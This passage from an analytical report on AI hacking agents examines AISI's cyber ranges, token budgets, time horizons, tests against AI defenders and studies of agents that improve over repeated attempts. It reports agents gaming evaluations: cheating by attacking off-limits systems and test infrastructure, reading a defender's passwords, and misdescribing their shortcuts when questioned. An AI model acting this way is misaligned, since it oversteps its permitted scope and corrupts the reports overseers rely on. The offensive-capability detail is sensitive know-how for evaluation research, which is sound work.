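The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares breaking into a network with building one.

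The results are strong evidence that the agents adapted within a session. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Nobody could have written the attack beforehand, because even the designers had not intended the range to have a way in. JADEPUFFER's agent repaired a failed login in 42 seconds, whereas these agents had to keep finding and solving problems for hours.

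These results are not evidence of learning between attacks. AISI had never used the range before, so the first successful run can't have drawn on earlier experience of it. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's new model.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that limit what the models will do for ordinary users.
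- Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study of ranges with defenders, found that adding AI defenders made attackers succeed less often.
- A setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they in effect started as if an attacker already had a foothold.

Because of the setup error, it is unclear whether the models could have entered the network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or leave accounts and files online for later agents, as one agent did in July.

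AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' abilities, since a different setup might bring out more. It would be misleading as a forecast of their success against a company with active defenders, who can stop an attack if they notice it.

### More tokens in one attempt

An agent can get much further in an attack with more tokens. In AISI's comparison of seven models, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% in relative terms. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps instead of 9.8. No model had completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have missed every complete attack.

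Shorter tasks show the same effect. In its study with the security testing company Irregular, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The overall success rate increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, but uses twice as many extra tokens as the previous doubling. For example, going from 10 million to 20 million tokens uses 10 million more, while going from 50 million to 100 million uses 50 million more for a similar gain. The formula can't hold for every budget, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

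Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take, across 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluator METR. The token count rose as the human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so an agent would need about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long.

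Extra tokens let an agent try more ideas and correct more mistakes within one attempt, but that is not learning between attempts. An agent that had learned should need fewer tokens for later attempts than for earlier ones on comparable targets. The published medians for Zero Energy can't show such a trend, because a median doesn't depend on the order of the runs.

An attacker can also divide the tokens among several attempts. A model that completes 30% of its attacks has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. This assumes the target doesn't change its defences after the first few failures.

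Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If the budget for each attempt is too small, almost none succeed, but if it is too large, the attacker keeps paying for many attempts that can no longer recover. The cost per success is lowest at a budget somewhere in between, and an attacker who found that budget could carry out more break-ins for the same money.

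### Cyber time horizons

AISI summarises progress on its shorter tasks with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The figure doesn't measure how long the model can work or how long it takes to finish a task.

To calculate a time horizon, AISI gives a model many tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. It records how often the model succeeds, then fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time humans need for the tasks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

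If time horizons grow exponentially, they follow the equation

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

where H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time. AISI has had to revise T sharply. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would make the time horizon almost three times as long after a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or almost six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether they had started a new, faster trend.

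The February estimate of the doubling time changed little when AISI left out any one model, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate was also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks. But for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

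The token budget also has a large effect on individual time horizons. For the best models at the time, AISI's estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is especially uncertain. In May, the longest task in the collection took 12 hours, and only six took 8 hours or more. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, it must have extrapolated the 14-hour estimate from shorter ones.

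A doubling time describes progress across a series of different models. It can help predict how much an attacker would gain by switching to a newer model, but not whether a tool improves while it uses the same model.

### When a test becomes too easy

The shorter tasks are capture-the-flag exercises that each test a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. According to AISI, models in 2023 could complete tasks suited to people with less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require ten or more years of experience. By April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. All the leading models had fully solved the basic tasks by February 2026.

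A near-perfect score still shows that a model has the skills tested. It can also help researchers judge weaker models, such as those that run on an attacker's own computers, by how close they come to it. But it can't show which of two excellent models is better. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, so a much stronger model could not have scored higher on them.

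Harder tests can again show a difference between models. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

High scores on single tasks also don't guarantee that a model will complete a whole attack. The version of Mythos Preview that succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks completed The Last Ones in only 30% of its attempts. There it had to combine many skills and keep track of its progress for much longer.

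Researchers can't use a test to detect learning if the agent solves every task on its first attempt, because its score can't improve. Tasks that the agent never solves are almost as uninformative, because it may learn something useful and still score zero. To measure learning, researchers need new tasks that the agent solves some of the time.

### Shortcuts to the flag

Capturing a flag proves that an agent obtained a hidden string, but not that it used the intended method. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The word doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the test software for the answer.

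Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had told them to. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried in 67 of 475 runs. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. It used another AI model to search the records and treats the results as minimums because that model may have missed some attempts.

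In one case, a mistake by AISI made a task impossible. The agent kept looking for another way to get the flag and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Like the agents with impossible tasks on ExploitGym, this one adapted to an obstacle by attacking an off-limits target.

AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes scores, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected the scores. However, reviewers can miss shortcuts they don't recognise. The agents' own accounts are little help, because when AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned the shortcut in their written reasoning.

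Shortcuts would cause even more trouble in a test of learning. An agent with a lasting memory could find a flaw in the scoring software during one task, save a note about it and exploit the flaw in every later task. Its success rate on new targets would rise even though the model, token budget and human help stayed the same. Researchers would have to check how it obtained the flags to see that it had learned to exploit the scoring software and was no better at breaking into computers.

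## Tests with active defenders and on a live network

An agent on a range without active defenders can make thousands of noisy attempts, and any route it finds stays open. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the institute's ranges also had no penalties for setting off alerts. Under these conditions, an agent may succeed by changing its method when something fails, but it may also succeed by repeating the same method or working through a list until something works. Such persistence is less likely to be enough if a defender closes the route during the attack.

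Four studies published between October 2025 and June 2026 tested attack agents in more demanding settings, against AI defenders, security software or a real university network.

### The same network with and without defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by the security company Alias Robotics and several partners, ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6 in every defended test. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

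Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source test platform, where each attack lasted up to an hour:

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 computers | Flags captured, 30 computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender guarding one computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender in control of every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

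Defenders that covered the whole network stopped the attacker completely, whichever model they used. Guarding a single computer made little difference on the larger network. In one of those tests the attacker captured 21 flags, compared with 20 without any defence, so small differences between runs mean little.

Some of the paper's percentages overstate the defenders' success. It gives a 33% success rate to a defender that changed nothing, because it counts the ten flags that the attacker also missed without a defender. It also says the attacker fell from 100% to 0% on the larger network, although the attacker had started from 20 of 30 flags, or 67%.

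On the larger network, the successful defenders made every server unreachable. The test didn't score whether services kept working, so a defence that would have shut down a real company counted as a complete success. The test was also a poor measure of adaptation, because the attacker had no route left to find.

When a defender guarded the main web server on the smaller network, the attacker got in through another server with the same flaw and captured four flags. The attacker may have been carrying out the half of its plan that still worked rather than changing the plan, since the attack on the undefended network had used both servers.

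### A password that did not exist before the attack

The study also used two private exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies simulated networks to governments and armed forces. One modelled a company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a map of the network and the administrator passwords. The score was the number of computers the attacker fully controlled:

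| Network | Defender | Duration | Computers taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None, several sessions | About 48 h in total | 16, including one beyond the original 15 |
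| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company network, the Opus defender changed the passwords of all the central accounts. It detected 6,192 login guesses and blocked the address they came from. But it overlooked the monitoring system, which still had its factory password and had recorded the defender's commands. The attacker found a new administrator password in those records and used it to take over the central accounts.

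This is the study's best evidence of adaptation to a defender's move. The password did not exist until the defender created it, so no plan made in advance could have included it. The agent had also used the monitoring system in the undefended attack, but searching it for the defender's changes was new. The thousands of login guesses in the same attack show persistence.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that this defender cut the number of computers the attacker took over by 45%, from 11 to 6. But the attacker had also taken only 6 in its first session without a defender, when some workstations crashed. Because there was only one defended run, the lower count could easily be due to chance. The tripled duration is somewhat better evidence that the defender made the attack harder.

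The drop from 16 computers to none on the other network is also less dramatic than it looks. Without a defender, the agent took over 3 computers in its first session, which lasted a little over four hours, and needed about 48 hours to reach 16. Each defended attack was a single session of less than seven hours. The researchers stopped both after long periods without progress, so more time might not have helped, but it is fairer to compare the defended results with 3 computers than with 16.

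The alias2-mini defender contributed little to its perfect score there. It put firewall rules on its own machine and watched a part of the network that the attacker wasn't using. Strong passwords, limits on login attempts and other existing protections kept the attacker out. The attacker therefore faced mostly static obstacles, even though the study counts this as a defended run.

The Opus defender did respond, detecting the attacking agent after 32 minutes and blocking it 16 minutes later. The agent then spent about six hours trying to get around the block. It tried four kinds of evasion and wrote two tools of its own, which got it partly past the block but not into any computer.

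Counting the methods an agent tries is therefore a poor way to measure how well it adapts, because an agent that has found a way in has little reason to look for another. On the network where the attacker took nothing, the paper lists four evasion methods against the Opus defender and six against alias2-mini. On the company network, where the attacker succeeded, the paper lists one against Opus and none against alias2-mini.

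An agent that repeats an approach because it has lost the record of trying it can also look persistent to a defender watching the network. In sessions longer than eight hours, the scaffold had to shorten the agent's history, which removed passwords and scan results. The agent then scanned the same computers again and repeated steps it had already completed.

When blocked, agents sometimes attacked the range's own infrastructure or the defender's machine, until the researchers told them not to. In one test, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers later separated the two. By exploiting the shared computer, the attacker adapted to a flaw in the test, as with the shortcuts AISI found, and this would have inflated its results.

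The results don't establish how well AI defenders would do against a careful attacker. The attacking agent was noisy, and so easier to detect, even though it was instructed to be stealthy. Opus 4.6 was also much weaker than the models that later beat AISI's hardest range, but a newer defender would be stronger too.

### A defence that keeps services running

A defender can stop every attack by switching everything off, so a fair test has to check that services still work. An earlier study, *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), checked this in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security exercises. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

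The 23 matches gave results for 46 teams:

| Result | Teams | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and all services kept running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

When any repair counted as a success, the defence rate was 54.3%, compared with an attack rate of 28.3%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0193), so a gap at least this large would be unlikely if the true rates were equal. The defenders' advantage disappeared when they also had to keep services running. Neither of the stricter defence rates differed significantly from the attack rate.

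That doesn't show that attack and defence were equally effective, because 46 teams are too few to rule out a large difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between 28.3% and 15.2% runs from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favour to about 30 in the attackers'.

The strictest measure also gives defenders little credit. Attackers got into 13 machines and did not get into the other 33, but only 7 counted as fully defended. Defenders got no credit for a machine that nobody entered if they repaired nothing or a service went down. But the attackers' weakness probably explains why they did not get into many of the 33. Twelve matches ended in a draw, and teams won only three by capturing flags.

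The counts show how each match ended, but not whether a repair came before the attacker arrived or whether the attacker tried something else afterwards.

Other work mostly confirms that success is harder against an active opponent. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but succeeded only 20 to 40% of the time in attack-and-defence contests. Another paper with the main title *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) gave strategic guidance to a team's attacker, its defender or both. Guiding only the attacker did not make up for an unguided defence.

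A much larger contest, CyberArena, followed in October 2026. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes 466 matches between 12 combinations of model and scaffold. Each match has three 20-minute rounds. New targets appear in every round, but defenders' repairs stay in place. Teams lose points if their services stop working properly.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 had all solved the same 30 tasks when nobody defended the targets. By the third round of the contest, they captured the flags for those tasks only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time. Repairs probably explain much of the drop. But the agents also had to defend their own services and work within 20-minute rounds, so some may have failed because they were busy or ran out of time.

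机器之心 also mentions a match in which a repair stopped an attacker from replaying an attack, and another in which the attacker got around a repair. The second match is better evidence of adaptation than anything in the 2025 match totals, because the agent overcame a defender's move while the service still had to work. The news report doesn't give the frequency of either outcome.

In CyberArena, models that attacked well usually defended well too, with a correlation of 0.85. The advantage in a given contest may therefore depend more on which side has the better model than on which side is attacking, so the question of whether AI favours attackers or defenders seems too simple.

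### Security software and decoys

Real networks usually have both automatic protections and people who respond to attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included both in eight simulated company networks with 156 computers in total. Only 43 were on a route the attack required, and the rest were decoys. Some networks had antivirus software or honeypots, and in some an AI agent acted as a defender and reacted to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins.

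The researchers tested six combinations of model and scaffold, allowing three attempts at each task and up to two hours per attempt. GPT-5.5 with Codex did best, completing an average of 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. It completed 46.3% when given a map and hints about specific weaknesses. In a separate test of breaking into web applications from outside, it found and exploited 16.1% of the known flaws.

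When defences blocked them, agents could change tactics and regain access, but they were noisy and repeatedly set off honeypots.

The overall score combines networks with different layouts and defences, so it doesn't show how much the defences reduced the agents' success. Results also varied widely between attempts by the same agent on the same network, so one successful change of tactics is weak evidence that the agent can change tactics reliably. Claude Opus 4.7's score also excludes 12 attempts that ended when the model refused to continue.

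Agents struggled with the networks even where they had no defence to overcome. They spent many steps on computers that had no useful weakness, and after taking over a computer, they often failed to search it for information that would lead to the next one. So an agent that stops making progress may have missed a clue rather than failed to respond to a defender.

### Second place on a university network

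Simulated networks leave out much of the disorder of real ones. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 computers. One agent, ARTEMIS, was the researchers' own scaffold, which runs several agents in parallel, keeps notes and checks findings before submitting them. The professionals had up to 10 hours, and the researchers scored only ARTEMIS's first 10 hours.

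The score combined the severity of each flaw with the skill needed to find and exploit it. A version of ARTEMIS that used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. Nine of its 11 reports were valid. Another version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh, with six of its 11 reports valid.

ARTEMIS's second place depended partly on the scoring. One professional found 13 valid flaws and had a higher severity total than ARTEMIS, but ranked below it because the flaws took less skill. The abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version in second place cost $59 an hour.

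The university's IT staff knew about the test and watched the network, but did not try to stop the participants. The staff approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS faced existing protections such as firewalls and regular software updates, but nobody tried to remove it from the network. The study can't show how soon a normal security team would have stopped it, or whether it would then have found another way in.

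The professionals had the same advantage, so the comparison was fair under these conditions. Active defenders could still change the ranking, because detection would hurt a noisy participant more than a careful one. Ten professionals and one scored run of each version of ARTEMIS are also too little data to reliably rank people and agents in general.

The real network had obstacles that nobody had designed for the test. One old server had a web page that modern browsers refused to open, and the professionals gave up on it. ARTEMIS got in by using text commands instead of a browser. It probably succeeded more because of its tools than because of an ability to change plans. The same tools were a disadvantage elsewhere, because ARTEMIS struggled with programs that require clicking on a screen.

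ARTEMIS also mistook some failures for successes, so it had no reason to change its approach in those cases. After a failed login, for example, a server sent it back to the login page, and it reported that it had logged in.

ARTEMIS also sometimes moved on too soon. It reported minor flaws in a remote-control program but missed a far more serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could exploit these flaws but often failed to find them without hints. Researchers who looked only at its score could easily mistake this weakness for poor adaptation.

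### What each design can isolate

The four studies answer different questions about how agents respond:

| Study | What the attacker faced | What the design can isolate | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | The same networks with and without AI defenders | The effect of adding a defender, given enough runs | Whether the defender's response or its earlier preparation made the difference |
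| Balassone and colleagues | An opponent repairing an identical machine | The cost to defenders of keeping services running | Whether attackers changed methods after a repair |
| Liu and colleagues on AgentCyberRange | Security software, decoys and sometimes a simulated defender | Responses to specific obstacles, from the agents' records | How much each defence affected the overall score |
| Lin and colleagues | A real network whose defenders stood aside | Performance among real systems and existing protections | Any response to an active defender |

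Antivirus software that always blocks the same files is a static obstacle, even though it acts during the attack. An agent can keep testing variations until one gets through. But if a defender sees the new variation and changes the rules, what the agent just learned may no longer be true.

AI defenders are also an imperfect substitute for people. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports on a live contest in which a team of up to 32 AI agents defended a network with little human help. The attackers also used AI agents, but supervised them closely. The AI team came seventh of 11, competing against ten teams of college students. The ranking is a rough guide because different attackers faced different teams, but an agent that beats an AI defender might still lose to a good human team.

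### Separating adaptation from persistence

An attacker can react to a defender without changing its method. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) describes an attacking agent that periodically checks whether the defence has removed its program and, if so, repeats the original attack. This counts as in-session adaptation, but it doesn't show that the agent could find a new method if the old one stopped working.

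To test for that, researchers need timestamps for every defensive move and the attacker's next actions. They can then check whether the attacker changed its method after the move or had already planned to use another route. They also need to measure how often the attacker repeats a blocked action, and whether the earlier failure was still in its history each time. Otherwise, an agent that had lost the record of the failure would get the same score as one that still had it and repeated the action anyway.

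The defender's moves should vary at random. For example, the defender could close the route the agent is using in half of the runs and leave it open in the other half. If agents switched methods equally often in both halves, the defender's move would not explain the switch.

Running a simple program that replays the agent's original attack would measure how often repetition alone regains access after a defender closes the agent's route. Subtracting the program's success rate from the agent's estimates how much the agent gains from doing something other than repeating itself. If the agent regains access in 12 of 20 runs and the program in 9 of 20, persistence could account for most of the agent's recoveries. Researchers already test defenders against fixed attackers. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), for example, uses an automated attacker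 with set strategies.

The agent's records can show what success rates miss. *CTFExplorer* (2026) examines both whether agents succeed and how they handle mistaken ideas about a target. Researchers could use the same approach to distinguish an agent that correctly identifies a new block from one that gets around it by trying things at random. They would also have to keep at least one other route open and check that normal services still worked, because if a defender has switched off every server, the attacker's failure is no evidence that it can't adapt.

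## Tests of improvement over repeated attempts

Several published studies have tested whether hacking agents learn from their earlier attempts. Some agents did better on a target when they could retry it, and in a few experiments agents also improved on tasks they had not seen. But part of the improvement on new tasks came from information people had supplied, or from fixing errors that had little to do with hacking.

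### A gain of 40% in eight GPU-hours

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues argued that tests of a fixed agent understate the risk because an attacker can modify the agent. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in worked, and has a financial reason to keep trying.

The Princeton-led team tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a freely available model, on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a collection of exercises from a competition for high school students. They gave an imaginary attacker eight hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could use only the model's own attempts, without help from a human expert or a stronger model.

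Within this budget, the agent's performance rose by more than 40% relative to the unmodified agent, which solved 58% of the tasks in a single attempt. A 40% gain brings that to about 81%, an increase of 23 percentage points. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a summary from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives the gain as "over 40% compared to the baseline", which a reader could mistake for percentage points and conclude that the agent solved almost every task.

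The two percentages also count different things. The 58% is the success rate for one attempt, while the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. In the method that did best, the model reviewed its last failed attempt at a task and added advice to its own instructions before trying again. The researchers also had the agent simply repeat each task without advice:

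| Attempts per task | Unsolved with advice (of 36) | Unsolved without advice (of 36) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.20 | 15.08 |
| 5 | 8.00 | 8.86 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 6.99 |

(The numbers are averages. There is no advice yet on the first attempt, so the difference in the top row is chance.)

After ten attempts, the agent had solved 81.4% of the tasks with advice and 80.6% without it, so repetition alone explains nearly all of the gain. Advice may have made the search a little faster, since the agent got as far in five attempts with advice as in seven without it. But each attempt with advice used more computing time. Eight GPU-hours allowed up to 33 attempts without advice or 15 with it, so comparing the methods by number of attempts makes advice look more efficient than it is. Wei and colleagues still rank advice as the riskiest method within their compute budget.

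Repetition works only if the attacker can start again. An attacker can try to decode a stolen file any number of times, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. For targets that limit retries, the researchers counted only the first attempt, so the agent had to improve before it reached the target.

### Practice on other tasks

Two of the Princeton-led experiments came closer to testing for learning. The agent practised on 54 InterCode tasks, and the researchers then measured its success on the other 36.

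In one of these experiments, the researchers retrained the model's weights on 33 of its own successful attempts. The paper's main text says the retrained model consistently did better on the new tasks, but its detailed count shows slightly more failures after retraining. The agent left an average of 16.2 tasks unsolved before the training and 16.8 or 16.6 afterwards, depending on how long it lasted.

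In the other, the model rewrote the workflow in its scaffold, and the number of unsolved tasks fell from 16.2 to 13.2, raising its success rate from 55% to 63%. The tasks were new and the model itself had not changed, so the result fits the definition of self-improvement, although people had set up the process and supplied the practice tasks.

It is less clear that the agent got better at hacking. Much of the improvement could come from better formatting. An average of 2.9 tasks originally failed because the scaffold couldn't read the agent's replies, and these failures disappeared with the new workflow. Meanwhile, the number of tasks on which the agent ran out of steps rose from 7.3 to 9.4. The agent also stopped improving early, with 13.2 tasks unsolved after two rounds of changes and 13.4 after nine.

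The paper's error bars reflect how much results varied between attempts at the same tasks, but not how much they might vary with different tasks. With only 36 tasks, the second source of uncertainty could easily be larger.

Wei and colleagues also looked at how developers and governments had tested earlier models. OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic allowed 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American governments allowed 10 in a joint test of OpenAI's o1. None of them let an agent revise its instructions, workflow or weights between attempts. The reports on these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to how developers test current models.

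### Better than starting again

A year later, *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage over plain repetition. The agent revised its own scaffold after failing to break into a target, then tried the same target again. The study compared it with an unmodified copy running on the same model and gave each up to 16 attempts per target.

Averaged over four models and four sets of tasks, the agent that revised itself solved 13.6 percentage points more of the targets than the unmodified agent. The gain was at least 5 points in every combination of model and task set. More attempts would have helped much less than the revisions did, since going from 4 attempts to 16 raised the unmodified agent's success rate by only 1.4 points.

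The self-revising agent also used 17.5% fewer tokens than the unmodified one. Part of that saving may come from the test setup, because the self-revising agent stopped as soon as it solved a target, while the unmodified one ran 16 times on each target.

CyberEvolver thus kept something useful from one attempt to the next. But it began each new target with the original scaffold, so nothing it learned about one target helped with another. Fan and colleagues say they did not study transfer between targets, partly because existing benchmarks don't group similar flaws closely enough. A tool that improves only against a single target is still a threat to an organisation that an attacker can attack repeatedly.

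The same paper includes a test of ACE, an existing method in which an agent keeps one set of notes for all its tasks. The main comparison is unfair to ACE because it sets ACE's success within 4 attempts against the unmodified agent's success within 16. When both had 4 attempts, ACE did better in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task set, worse in 9 and equally well in one. Its average success rate was about 2 percentage points lower. One set contained only 33 tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change an individual result by several points. Overall, there is no sign that notes from other targets helped.

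Fan and colleagues think this is because hacking targets differ so much. A lesson that is right for one server may be irrelevant or wrong for the next. If they are right, it will be harder for attack tools to learn lessons that apply across targets than to learn about a single victim.

### Memory from one task to the next

A study by researchers mostly at Google reached a more favourable result. He, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RedTeam*, built a team of agents with a long-term memory, then measured its success with the memory on and off. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro in both cases:

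| Task set | Memory on | Memory off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench: capture-the-flag exercises | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| BountyBench: exploiting flaws | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| BountyBench: finding flaws | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 31.5% | 22.6% |

The memory helped on every set, but some gains are small in absolute terms. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a gain of 9.1 percentage points is fewer than four tasks.

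More importantly, the researchers had put a small selection of advice from security databases and human experts into the memory at the start. Turning the memory off removed that advice along with anything the agents had learned themselves, so the table can't show how much their own experience contributed.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues separated the effect of the experts' advice from that of the system's own additions to its memory. They ran four versions of the system through a sequence of CyberGym tasks. One had no memory, and another had the experts' advice but could not add to it. The other two added to their memory after each task, one starting with an empty memory and the other with the experts' advice. These two improved over the sequence, while the first two soon levelled off. The version that started empty gradually caught up with the versions given advice.

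This is good evidence that a system's own experience with hacking tasks can help it with later ones. A change in task difficulty would have affected all four versions, and no newer model was introduced partway through.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. The published curves show the average success rate over a moving window of 100 tasks. Neighbouring points share 99 of their 100 tasks, so a curve can rise smoothly even with few independent measurements. The effect also depends on how similar the tasks were. If several involved the same program, notes about that program would help with all of them but be of little use elsewhere. Reproducing a known flaw is also only one part of an attack on a real network.

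### Instructions that help with new tasks

Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains on new hacking tasks in *SelfOp*. They kept the model's weights and scaffold fixed and let the model revise only its written instructions, using its results on fewer than 200 practice tasks from CyberGym. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 38% to 55%, and the larger GPT-5.4's rose from 49% to 67.5%. These are gains of 17 and 18.5 percentage points, whereas the Princeton-led team's 40% is not in percentage points.

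The instructions also worked for a model that had not written them. GPT-5.4-mini reached 65% with GPT-5.4's instructions, a better result than with its own, and GPT-5.4 reached 62% with GPT-5.4-mini's. The instructions therefore probably did more than correct one model's peculiar habits.

But the model learned from human answers as well as from its own experience. During practice, it could use descriptions of the flaws, security advisories and the fixes that programmers had written. A fix can show where a flaw is and what causes it. Attackers can get the same kind of material for known flaws, but not for flaws that nobody has found yet.

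The study also shows how easily researchers can overestimate improvement. While developing the method, Ullah and colleagues tried several approaches to revising the instructions and used 40 tasks to choose the best version from each. The best versions from three of these approaches each solved 50% of those tasks, but they solved 48%, 41% and 39% of 80 other tasks. A later version solved 62.5% of the tasks used for choosing but only 51% of the others.

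Some of the versions had just been lucky on the 40 tasks. Researchers who test a dozen versions and report the best score will usually find an improvement, even if no version is really better. They also need to test on tasks that weren't used to choose the best version. This is expensive with agents, and running the 80 extra tasks on every version cost the team $1,400.

### Controls for other explanations

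Each of the usual controls rules out a different explanation for a rising success rate:

| Control | What it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| The same model throughout | The developer released a better model |
| The same token budget | The agent had more or longer attempts |
| Fresh tasks | The agent had already seen the target or its solution |
| Memory on and off | Something other than the memory changed over time |
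| Repeated runs | One run happened to go well |

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents get further when they can use more computing power, so a fair comparison of agents with and without a memory needs equal token budgets. An equal number of attempts is not enough if the memory adds text to each one. He et al., for example, limited each exploitation attempt to 20 rounds, but 20 rounds with a memory may use more tokens than 20 without.

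Hacking agents can score much lower on new tasks than on old ones. *CTFusion* (2026) tested two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, in live competitions and on an older public set of tasks. With three attempts per task, EnIGMA solved 7.2% of the live tasks and 16.3% of the older ones, while D-CIPHER solved 5.3% and 12.6%. The models' training data may have included solutions to the older tasks, but the live tasks may also have been harder.

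Fresh tasks can also hide learning. If an agent practises on old tasks and then faces harder new ones, its success rate may fall even though it has learned something. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the tasks for both rounds at random from one collection. Comparing scores from separate collections does not solve the problem. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes one agent that solved 86.7% of 15 custom problems and another that solved 19.0% of a public set, and rightly treats the two figures as not comparable.

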